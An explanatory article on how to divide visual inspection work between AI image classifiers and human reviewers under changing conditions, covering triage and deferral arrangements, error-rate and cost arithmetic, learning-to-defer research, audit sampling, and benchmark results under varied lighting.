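# Human-AI collaboration or autonomous operation in AI inspection: choosing the level of human involvement where conditions vary

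## What AI inspection is and how people and machines can share it

AI inspection uses image-recognition software to judge whether an item, an image or a structure has a defect, a hazard or forbidden content. Factories apply it to their products, airports to X-rayed bags, railways to track, bridge owners to concrete and steel, and hospitals to mammograms. In most systems, engineers train a model on images that people have already labelled. The model then gives each new image a score, and a threshold turns the score into a "pass" or an alarm. A lower threshold catches more defects but also flags more sound items. Whoever installs the system has to choose whether a person makes every decision with the AI's help, reviews part of its output, or only audits it afterwards.

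The inspection of soldered circuit boards shows what the choice involves. After soldering, a camera station measures every joint and compares the measurements with limits set by a test engineer. Boards within the limits move on, and the station flags the rest for a worker to recheck. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, analysed production data in which about 99% of these flags were false. They then tested AI models that screen the flags before the worker sees them and discard those they class as false. A model had to discard at least 40% of the false flags and let through at most 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets, on average, in ordinary testing. On boards made later, the same models let through between 5% and 15% of the defects, from the first period onward.

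The owner of such a line can have the worker check every flag, which means roughly ninety-nine needless checks per bad joint, or install the gate and let through defects that the worker might have stopped. There are also several options in between.

### Where the variability comes from

The gate failed because production had changed. Some clusters of measurements appear only in certain periods, so the later joints were unlike those in the training set. A high-variability environment is one like this, where items, defects, viewing conditions or acceptance standards change in ways the training did not fully cover. Each of these four kinds of change needs its own remedy, because fixing one does little for the others. For example, better lighting will not help a model detect a defect that was absent from its training data.

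The items being inspected may vary. Rao, Heidary and Williams (2023), in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*, worked with 15,387 identical circuit boards made in nine days, so their model faced very little variation. They warn that a model trained on one board design may not transfer to another. Many plants assemble a changing mix of designs, and *DVQI* (2023), a paper on a commercial board inspection system, notes that these plants often still rely on people.

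Defects vary even when the items do not. Most are rare, which leaves few examples to learn from, and some are new. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a system built at the physics laboratory CERN to find scratches and dust on detector sensors. In a test on 5,030 images, it missed twelve faulty ones. Ten showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed new kinds of flaw. People also have difficulty with unfamiliar items. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes an easier and a harder version of a bag search for airport officers. To create them, the researchers took half of the weapons and other forbidden items from the officers' training system and made new recordings of different items for the other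 half.

Viewing conditions change the image without changing the object. At CERN, zoom, alignment and room lighting varied between scans enough to alter the overall colour of the images. To handle this, the team trained a network only on 16,000 normal images. It reconstructs each new image as if the surface were normal, and a second network then looks for flaws in the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Hospital scanners pose a similar problem. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool on 10,889 women at a Scottish screening service. The service paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study because earlier work had indicated that such changes may affect the AI. Few factories could pause equipment changes for long.

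The standard of acceptance is the least visible of the four, because it can change while the image stays the same. Test engineers revise the permitted measurements of a solder joint as the process improves. Airports Council International's *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screning* (2026) describes scanners that let passengers leave electronics and approved liquids in their bags "where regulations permit", so the same bottle can be forbidden at one airport and acceptable at the next. People also apply a fixed standard unevenly. On the line that Rao and colleagues studied, a second worker with a microscope cleared about a fifth of the parts that the first worker had rejected.

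### The arrangements

The table below lists ways to share inspection, roughly from the most human involvement to the least. Where the two one-sided triages and deferral rank depends on how many items the AI passes, rejects or marks as uncertain. When defects are rare, for example, reviewing the AI's passes takes more work than reviewing its rejections. In every row but the last, catching an error means correcting it before the decision takes effect.

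| Arrangement | How it works | Who can still catch a miss | Who can still catch a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A person judges every item without AI | Only a later check, such as an electrical test | Whoever examines the rejected item next |
| AI advises | The AI marks or scores the image; a person decides every case | The person, by looking beyond the marks | The person, by dismissing the mark |
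| Independent judgement | The AI and a person judge separately, and a rule settles disagreements | The other judge, if the rule upholds the alarm | An arbiter; nobody, if one alarm is enough to reject |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "reject" | The AI's rejections stand; a person reviews its passes | The reviewer | Nobody |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "pass" | The AI's passes stand; a person reviews its rejections | Nobody | The reviewer |
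| Deferral by confidence | Clear scores settle the case; a person judges the uncertain ones | The person, among uncertain cases only | The person, among uncertain cases only |
| Autonomous operation with audit sampling | The AI settles every case; people check a random share | An auditor, in the sample only and often too late for that item | An auditor, if the sample includes rejections |

A person inspecting alone is an imperfect baseline because people miss many defects. *DVQI* cites a finding from Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, that inspectors miss 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of task. Grönroos and colleagues explain that operators tire and get used to seeing no defects as they look through hundreds of normal images to find a few faulty ones, and that the operators sharing the job differ in experience and alertness.

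When AI acts as an adviser, a person is in a position to correct every error, but this makes the arrangement safer than the others only if the person keeps checking. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations without checking them enough, can leave a person formally in charge of decisions that the software has in effect made.

Independent judgement guards against this by hiding the AI's answer until the person has given one. It was the most common design among the 13 breast-screening studies that Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In this design the AI replaces one of them, and another radiologist settles any disagreement. A simpler version recalls a woman for further tests if either the AI or the radiologist flags her mammogram. In a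 German simulation, that rule found no more cancers than ordinary double reading, while recalls rose from 13% to as much as 25%. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes a more cautious variant, in which the AI counts as the second reader only when neither it nor the first radiologist recommends recall, so every suspected cancer still gets a second human reading.

Triage saves more labour, and it makes one kind of error final. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) compares the two one-sided forms under the names "Clear-priority" (the AI's pass stands) and "Reject-priority" (its rejection stands). The data are 33,819 bag images from airport checkpoints, with the decisions that more than 100 officers had made on them and an expert's later verdicts. Recombining the paper's counts gives these results:

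| Arrangement | Bags with forbidden items caught | Harmless bags rejected | Images for a person to view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 33,819 |
| AI alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 0 |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "pass" | 86.3% | 1.9% | 13,240 |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "reject" | 100% | 22.6% | 20,579 |

When the AI's pass is final, a bag is rejected only if both the AI and the officer object, so an item missed by either gets through. When the AI's rejection is final, one objection is enough, so false alarms from both add up. The paper reports that the first arrangement catches 96.1%, but that figure includes 840 bags that the AI had rightly flagged and the officers had cleared. Under the paper's own procedure, an officer's "clear" overrides the AI's alarm, which lowers the share caught below what either achieves alone. The 100% for the second arrangement is also too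 high, because the counts leave out forbidden items that both the officer and the AI passed. The officers also made these decisions in ordinary work, and people who know that a machine has already flagged a bag may judge it differently. Still, it follows from the two arrangements that trusting the AI's pass leads to more misses and fewer false alarms than trusting its rejection. Which to trust depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm does and how valuable a person's time is. Airports where officers view only the images on which a machine has raised an alarm have chosen to trust the pass.

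In deferral by confidence, the AI decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and people judge the rest. In a Danish simulation included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, mammograms with an AI score below 5 were cleared without a radiologist reading them, those above 9.989 led straight to recall, and two radiologists read the rest. The method needs good calibration, meaning that the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Unfamiliar defects are a problem because the AI may confidently give them a low score, so they never reach the person who could have recognised them. The review also lists a scheme in which radiologists read every image and the score only determines whether one or two of them do so.

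In autonomous operation, people no longer make the individual decisions. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) outlines a factory version in which a model continuously labels samples and stores the results, and workers step in when they receive an alert or want to make spot checks. Pfab and Rothering point out a problem for their own gate: somebody has to label items correctly for anyone to know the miss rate, but the business case for the gate was to stop paying for those labels. Audit sampling, which means checking a random share of the AI's decisions, is the obvious remedy, though it works slowly when misses are rare. The CERN system, a triage that trusts the AI's pass decisions, spares the inspector 85% of the images and mixes 10% of the normal ones back in, partly to keep the inspector from approving every alarm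 by habit. With twelve misses among some 4,300 passed images, a 10% sample would contain about one miss on average and would have a more than one-in-four chance of containing none.

Engineers were ranking such divisions of labour long before image recognition worked well. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale for remotely controlled underwater machines. At the lowest level the person does everything, at a middle level the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the highest level the computer acts without regard to the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An AI that marks suspicious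 spots for a radiologist automates much of the analysis but none of the selection of an action. Triage fits both schemes awkwardly, because the level of automation depends on whether the AI passes or rejects an item.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are defective, a base rate of 1%. The system flags 95% of the defective items and 5% of the sound ones. It therefore catches 95 defects and misses 5, for a miss rate of 5%. Among the 9,900 sound items it raises 495 false alarms, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound items wrongly flagged, is also 5%. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is only about 16%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*:

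positive predictive value = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

A worker who reviews these alarms will find nothing wrong five times out of six. This can easily cause the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore true alarms after many false ones. Real production lines can have an even higher share of false alarms. In the data of Rao and colleagues, machines had flagged about 0.4% of some six million solder points, and the first worker agreed with about 4% of those flags. In the Scottish screening service, where about 1% of the women had cancer, the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms of women the radiologists had not recalled. De Vries and colleagues report that after another human review, 55 women came back for tests and 11 had cancer. That is one in five of those recalled, but fewer than one in a hundred of the AI's flags in this group. The group excluded the cancers that the radiologists had already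 found.

Positive predictive value depends so heavily on the base rate that a figure from a test set is a poor guide to performance on a working line. In *SolderNet* (2022), another paper on circuit-board inspection, 61% of the solder images showed defects. On that mix, about 97% of the alarms from the imaginary system above would be correct, with no change in its ability.

Plain accuracy misleads in the opposite way. A dummy program that dismissed every flag as a false alarm scored 99.2% accuracy on Pfab and Rothering's data but caught no defects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items caught and the share of sound items passed, gives the dummy 50% and the imaginary system 95%. Error rates also depend on the denominator. Factories often call misses "escapes" and false alarms "overkill", and *SolderNet* divides both by all items inspected. Calculated that way, the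 five misses above give an escape rate of 0.05%, one hundredth of the miss rate.

Psychologists also use a measure called d′ (the sensitivity index), which is meant to show how well inspectors tell defective items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. It equals z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve; the imaginary system scores about 3.3. Sterchi and colleagues tested the measure with 31 airport officers. When they told the officers to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although the officers' ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that forbidden items differ in how hard they are to see, so the evidence from dangerous bags is more spread out than the standard formula assumes. An alternative measure that allows for the wider spread stayed constant, and the researchers advise reporting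 it alongside d′. Comparing arrangements on d′ alone could therefore mislead, because an AI that makes people quicker to raise alarms could appear to have made them worse at telling defective items from sound ones.

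## Models of when to automate and when to add a person

Choosing between automation and human review depends on the costs of errors and of a person's time as well as on error rates, because a missed defect and a scrapped sound part seldom cost the same. Decision theory expresses all of these in one unit. For any single case, the AI should decide alone if the expected cost of its errors is lower than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. Including the reviewer's errors is important because a review replaces the AI's errors with a person's, which sometimes makes the outcome worse.

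### A worked example

Suppose that in some factory a miss costs 200, rejecting a sound part costs 5 and a review costs 1. The reviewer catches 90% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The AI gives each part a probability *p* of being defective. Passing the part costs 200 if it is defective and nothing otherwise, so 200*p* on average. Rejecting it costs 5(1 − *p*). A review costs 1 for the reviewer's time, plus 200 for each defective part that slips through and 5 for each sound part that the reviewer throws out:

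1 + 0.10 × 200*p* + 0.05 × 5(1 − *p*) = 1.25 + 19.75*p*

| Probability of a defect | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.27 | Pass |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 4.98 | 1.35 | Pass |
| 1% | 2.00 | 4.95 | 1.45 | Review |
| 3% | 6.00 | 4.85 | 1.84 | Review |
| 10% | 20.00 | 4.50 | 3.23 | Review |
| 50% | 100.00 | 2.50 | 11.13 | Reject |

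Passing and review cost the same at *p* = 1.25/180.25, or about 0.7%. Review and rejection cost the same at *p* = 3.75/24.75, or about 15.2%. Between those limits a person should look at the part, and outside them the AI should act alone. In general, with miss cost *M*, false-reject cost *R*, review cost *c*, and the reviewer's detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*:

lower limit = (*c* + *FR*) / (*DM* + *FR*)

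upper limit = ((1 − *F*)*R* − *c*) / ((1 − *D*)*M* + (1 − *F*)*R*)

The upper limit is low enough that even a part with a 50% chance of a defect, the most uncertain case, goes straight to scrap. This is because the reviewer misses one defect in ten. Out of 100 such parts, the reviewer would let through about five defective ones, at a cost of 1,000, while scrapping all 100 wastes only 250.

The limits also depend on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer catches only 60% of defects, review is worthwhile only between about 1.0% and 4.4%. A reviewer who catches fewer than about a quarter of defects is not worth consulting on any part, even at this low price.

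### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected loss, with a weight fixed in advance for each kind of outcome. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for declining to answer and showed how the error rate follows from that rule. Engineers call declining to answer a "reject", but "abstain" is clearer here because "reject" is confusing in a factory.

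*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule for two classes as a pair of thresholds. Any error carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. The machine labels an item "defective" if *p*, the probability of a defect, is above 1 − *c*, labels it "sound" if *p* is below *c*, and abstains in between. With *c* = 0.2, it abstains when *p* is between 20% and 80%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that *c* has to be below 0.5, since a coin flip has an average penalty of only 0.5.

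Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for abstaining, regardless of who takes over the case or how well they handle it. In the worked example, a fixed penalty of 1 would be equivalent to assuming that the reviewer never makes mistakes, and the review band would run from 0.5% to 80%. Nearly all of the difference between 80% and 15.2% comes from the reviewer's misses.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the actual errors of the person who receives it, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which that person's expected loss is the same on every case. In their example, a skin-cancer model does badly on melanomas without pigment. A model using Chow's rule would hand these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. Raghu, Blumer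 and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, concluded that choosing what to automate requires estimating both the AI's and the person's error on each case, because comparing the two overall is not enough.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to decide when to defer by giving it one extra output, "defer". The training data contain each case's true label and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the output for the true label, and rewards "defer" only where the expert was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule for accuracy, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best guess. Training classification and deferral together also helps a model of limited capacity, because it can use that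 capacity for the cases the expert handles less well.

Accuracy is the wrong target for most inspection, though. For the part with a 1% chance of a defect, the AI is right 99% of the time if it calls such parts sound, and the reviewer is right only about 95% of the time, so the accuracy rule leaves the part with the AI. Under the cost table, the part goes to the reviewer, because a miss costs forty times as much as a false reject. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for unequal costs, but most of their theory concerns the plain error rate. An implementer buying a deferral system should therefore ask whether it minimises cost or the error rate.

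### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the lighting over the line changes, and parts that the AI scores as 0.5% likely to be defective are really 3% likely to be. Based on the score, passing a part costs 1.00 and reviewing it costs 1.35, so the factory passes it. The true costs are 6.00 for passing and 1.84 for review, so the factory loses about 4.16 on every such part. Among 1,000 of these parts, 30 are defective, rather than the five expected from the score. The costs, the reviewer and the arithmetic are the same as before, but the rule fails because the AI's scores are no longer calibrated. The next section covers how often this happens in measured systems.

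Some calibration errors are harmless because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains, Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a case falls. For example, a part with a 3% chance of being defective goes to review even if it is scored at 5%. But the most important threshold in inspection is close to zero. An error of two and a half percentage points would hardly matter in the middle of the scale, but near zero it is enough to move a part from well inside the review band to the automatic passes.

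*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another remedy, which ignores the probabilities and sets the threshold from measured detection and false alarm rates. Both remedies correct for errors that show up in past data, so neither helps when an inspection system first runs under a new lamp.

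Another safeguard checks how closely an image resembles the training images. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where sound and defective items look alike, from novelty, where an item is unlike anything in the training set. An ordinary classifier learns only the border between classes, so it can confidently pass a new kind of flaw. To catch such a flaw, the system needs a second model, of what the training images looked like, that sends unfamiliar images to a person whatever the classifier's score. This check is easy to combine with one based on the classifier's score, so that a person sees the item if either check flags it.

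This is probably the most useful addition for a variable environment, but it can overload the reviewer, which the cost rule doesn't account for. After a change of lighting, every part may look unfamiliar and need review. The worked example gives each review a cost of 1 however many parts need one, but a reviewer with a thousand parts waiting will either fall behind or check them carelessly.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) criticize most deferral methods for assuming that it stays constant. They cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms, and the share of healthy cases they correctly passed fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the factory reviewer's false alarm rate rose by the same eleven percentage points, the lower limit for review would rise from 0.7%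 to about 1.0%.

Their system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and defers less when the expert tires. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose performance varied over the week in a pattern they took from a fatigue study and exaggerated. They measured AUROC, which is how well a system ranks images with a finding above those without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Averaged over 14 findings, it rose from 0.792 with ordinary deferral to 0.836 with their system.

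In a separate test with everyday photographs, the simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images, and most of the gain came from learning how each expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the set of available experts and their areas of skill change while the system learns. In its simulations, deferrals followed the shifts in skill, and accuracy fell slightly when fewer experts were available.

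Mou and colleagues assume that only the reviewer changes and that the relation between images and correct answers stays the same. A new lamp can violate both assumptions, since it may make the AI and the reviewer worse on the same day. Their method also learns about the reviewer only from the cases it defers, so a system that has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer cannot detect when that reviewer recovers. They suggest deferring a case occasionally to check.

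### When advice makes a person worse

In all of these models, either the AI or the person judges a case. When the AI instead advises the person, the person has to combine two opinions, and there is a typical mistake in doing so. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that also applies to inspection. One case in a thousand is positive, and the AI and the doctor each catch 70% of positives and wrongly flag 1% of negatives. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to about 6.5%, and flags from both raise it to 83% if they rest on independent evidence.

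But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same image, the second flag adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A person who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will act as if the probability were 83%, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

The model itself concerns the estimation of a quantity, which could be the depth of a crack. It has four variables. The precision of a source is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a more precise source has smaller errors. τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person weights each source by its precision, which is correct only if λ is zero. With *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared errors are:

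person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI advice: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Setting the second and third lines equal and simplifying shows that the AI alone beats the assisted person when

2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) > τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)

Overlap appears only on the left side, so the more overlap there is, the less precise the AI has to be to do better alone than the assisted person. Overlap harms the assisted person's performance because the advice contains less new information and the person counts the shared evidence twice. Neither problem affects the AI when it works alone.

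When τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and the person already has a quarter of the AI's evidence, the AI should work alone only if it is at least about 2.6 times as precise as the person. The required ratio falls to 1.4 when the person has half of the AI's evidence and to 1 when they have three quarters. Beyond three quarters, an assisted person never beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Whenever λ is above one half, advice from an AI with precision below (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1) leaves the person worse off than no advice.

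Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. That conclusion depends entirely on people misusing the AI, because in the same model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would always improve on the AI alone. But the model treats the person's time as free, and including its cost would favour automation sooner.

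The model assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is, which is a problem where conditions vary. When a change of lighting lowers the AI's precision, the person keeps giving its advice the old weight, and nobody can infer the new precision from the old threshold. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better model draws more evidence from the same pool, but that new sensors or a change in how people work would alter it. They leave measuring λ to future work, and nobody seems to have measured it on an inspection line. The model also scores squared error, which is quite different from a pass-or-reject decision with a forty-to-one cost ratio.

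Still, implementers can act on the model. A reviewer who sees only the camera image that the AI has just judged shares almost all of its evidence, including any glare that misled it. Where lighting and surfaces vary, review should be far more useful if the person can gather their own evidence by picking up the part and tilting it under a lamp, even if a flow chart shows both arrangements as the same "human in the loop".

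### Giving a person part of a case

A reviewer need not repeat the whole inspection. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, model the dispatching of single questions to a person. The AI rates every factor in a case, a person rates a few of them, and a formula combines the ratings into a prediction. Under squared error and a linear model, the value of asking a person about one factor is

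(effect on the outcome)² × (variation in the person's rating that the AI's ratings do not explain)

So a large gap between the AI's ratings and the person's does not by itself justify asking the person. If the AI rates every scratch exactly two points too severe, the formula can subtract two and no person has to look. A person's rating adds much more information when the AI gives every scratch the same rating, even if that rating is right on average.

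The test was to predict the average reviewer score for 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models rated ten aspects of each paper. With human ratings on only three aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 points, on a ten-point scale, of the error with human ratings on all ten. Having people rate the aspects with the largest expected disagreement worked clearly worse. A language model had extracted the "human ratings" from the published reviews, which probably makes the result look better than it is, as the authors acknowledge.

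The rule still worked fairly well when it was fitted on papers from 2019 and applied to those from 2021. With two of the three language models, however, it assigned people the question of significance instead of originality, and a fixed list of aspects did slightly better than the rule. Two years of change at one conference is also a milder test than an inspection system would face with a new supplier or a wet bridge.

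Rare factors are the more serious problem. The rule never selected the ethics question for a person to answer, because under 4% of reviews mentioned ethics and the ratings hardly varied. Most dangerous defects are similarly rare. The variance of a yes-or-no factor is its frequency times one minus its frequency, so if scratches occur on 20% of parts and cracks on 0.1%, and the AI's ratings explain neither, the variance for scratches is about 160 times as large. A crack would need to affect the outcome nearly 13 times as strongly as a scratch for the rule to rank questions about the two equally. Tan and colleagues recommend putting such factors on a protected list that a person always checks. In their data this took one extra question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy. Inspection seems to require such a list, and someone has to write it before the rare defect turns up.

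### Sorting whole tasks by risk and complexity

Many organisations will have none of these numbers when they decide. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) offers a framework for that situation, prompted partly by a meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two alone. The framework sorts tasks by complexity and by risk, meaning the consequences of an error. Autonomous AI handles simple, low-risk tasks, and AI assists a person with tasks in the middle. When both risk and complexity are high, the person leads and the AI plays an "adversarial" role by challenging the person's conclusion. The paper rates infrastructure inspection as intermediate in risk and moderate in complexity, so it recommends assistive AI.

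This is a reasonable first sorting, and it can account for things the cost rule ignores, such as who should hold authority and what the people affected would prefer. But it is much too coarse for designing a line. "Assistive" could cover several of the arrangements in the previous section, which differ in which errors a person can still catch. A single label also hides variation within a task. In the worked example, the same part, costs and reviewer lead to automatic passing at 0.5% and review at 1%.

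The middle of the grid also conflates two kinds of risk. The framework cites research on patients which found that AI is best left out for some at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is highest, and applies this to tasks of intermediate risk. But a patient's risk is the chance of disease (*p* in the worked example), while a task's risk is the harm from an error (*M*), and the two can vary independently. Taken literally, the finding would also mean that a bridge owner should leave AI out of uncertain cases, although the framework places bridge-like inspection under assistive AI and elsewhere describes effective collaboration as never leaving a person wholly without AI.

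Changing conditions also make the labels unstable. Inspecting photographs of a dry bridge deck under an overcast sky may be a simple task, but inspecting the same deck after rain may be hard. Afroogh and colleagues say that roles should adapt as risk and complexity change, but they don't specify what measurement would trigger the switch. They also say that the framework still needs validation in particular fields.

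### Auditing what the AI passes

Every model so far needs figures that go out of date, so someone has to keep checking them. Tan and colleagues recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases. They reason that AI errors repeat from case to case, whereas one person's slips are more scattered.

Suppose people recheck *n* randomly chosen items that passed inspection and find no defects. If a share *q* of all passed items were defective, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three. If people recheck 3,000 items and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all passed items are defective. One defect in the sample would raise this bound to about 0.16%.

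That share differs from the miss rate, which is the share of defective parts that the AI passes. If 1% of the parts on a line are defective and 0.1% of passed parts are bad, the AI misses roughly one defective part in ten. If only 0.1% of parts are defective, a program that passed everything would still have a 5% chance of a clean audit of 3,000 parts. The rarer the defect, the weaker the evidence from a clean audit that the AI can find it. Adding known defective parts to the stream tests this better, provided that their defects resemble those that will occur in production.

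The bound is looser if the auditor misses defects. An auditor who catches 90% of them raises it from 0.10% to 0.11%, which is tolerable. But an auditor who looks at the same image as the AI and overlooks the same things could report a clean result no matter how many passes are bad. An overall average can also hide a problem in one group of passes. If a tenth of the passes come from the night shift, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 300 of them, so a clean result bounds the night shift's share of bad passes only at 1%. That is above the 0.7% threshold for review in the worked example.

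Above all, the bound holds only while conditions stay as they were during sampling. In the earlier example, new lighting raised the defect rate to 3% among parts that the AI scores at 0.5%. An audit of these parts will find its first miss after about 33 checks on average. If people audit one in twenty of the parts the AI passes, about 670 will have gone through by then, about 20 of them defective. If the factory adds the new checks to its 3,000 earlier clean ones, the first miss gives a rate of only 0.03%, too low to raise concern. The count therefore has to start again whenever the lamp, the supplier or the product changes, so someone has to record those changes and tell the auditors.

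## Tests of AI alone when conditions change

Researchers can measure how a new lamp or product affects an inspection model by running the model on stored images, with no person involved. In most such tests, developers train the model only on images of sound items, because no plant can collect every possible defect before production starts. The model learns what normal items look like and scores how unusual each region of a new image is. Developers then test it on images of sound items and items with known defects, and use a separate test set to measure the effect of a change.

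*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of inspection models under changing light, built because models were scoring almost the same on older tests. The dataset has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including cans, fabric and rice. One hidden test set uses the same lighting as the training images. Another shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions per product, so any difference in score between the two sets comes from the light. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used these sets. The correct answers stayed on a server that accepted two submissions a week, which made it hard to tune a model to them.

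The labels also fix the acceptance standard in advance, so a test like this can't show what happens when a customer starts to reject scratches that used to pass.

### From scores to missed parts

A plant needs to know the number of misses per thousand parts, which is 1,000 × the base rate × the miss rate at the threshold in use. The usual benchmark scores don't give this number.

MVTec AD 2 is mainly scored by pixels. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are really defective, recall is the share of defective pixels that the model marks, and the score combines them:

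F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The competition calculated F1 from the pooled pixels of all images of a product, so large defects count for more. Suppose one part has a 9,100-pixel stain and nine others each have a 100-pixel scratch. A model that outlines the stain perfectly and marks nothing else has an F1 of 95%, although it misses nine of the ten defective parts. A model that marks a third of each defect, and nothing else, catches all ten parts but has an F1 of 50%.

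Image-level scores measure how well a model judges whole parts. The most common is AUROC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray test, given here as a percentage. It covers every threshold, including many that no factory would use. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the share of sound parts that a model can clear while missing at most 2% of defective ones. On images from a real production line, the detector PatchCore, which compares patches of an image with stored patches from sound parts, had an AUROC of 88.0% but could clear only 16.5% of sound parts. Another detector, MMR, had a slightly lower AUROC of 87.6% but could clear 27.6%.

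If ten in every thousand parts are defective, PatchCore and MMR would each miss 0.2 defective parts per thousand at that setting. Out of the same thousand, PatchCore would send about 827 sound parts to a person and MMR about 717. For a plant that wants to rely on the AI's decisions to pass parts, these counts are much more informative than AUROC.

### Changed lighting, camera angle and background

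Detectors have become much better at coping with new light. Before the 2025 competition, the best older model on MVTec AD 2 in regular light, MSFlow, fell from an F1 of 21.8% to 9.0% when the lighting varied. The 2025 winner fell only from 53.8% to 51.4%. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, raised both scores again, partly by randomly varying the brightness of the training images by up to 20%. Their results by product were:

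| Product | F1 in training light | F1 in mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The average fell by only three points, and cans and wall plugs accounted for more than three quarters of that drop. On cans, the method found almost nothing once the light varied, so the average is of little use to a can maker. The mixed set includes some images in the regular light, so it probably understates the effect of a lamp entirely new to the model.

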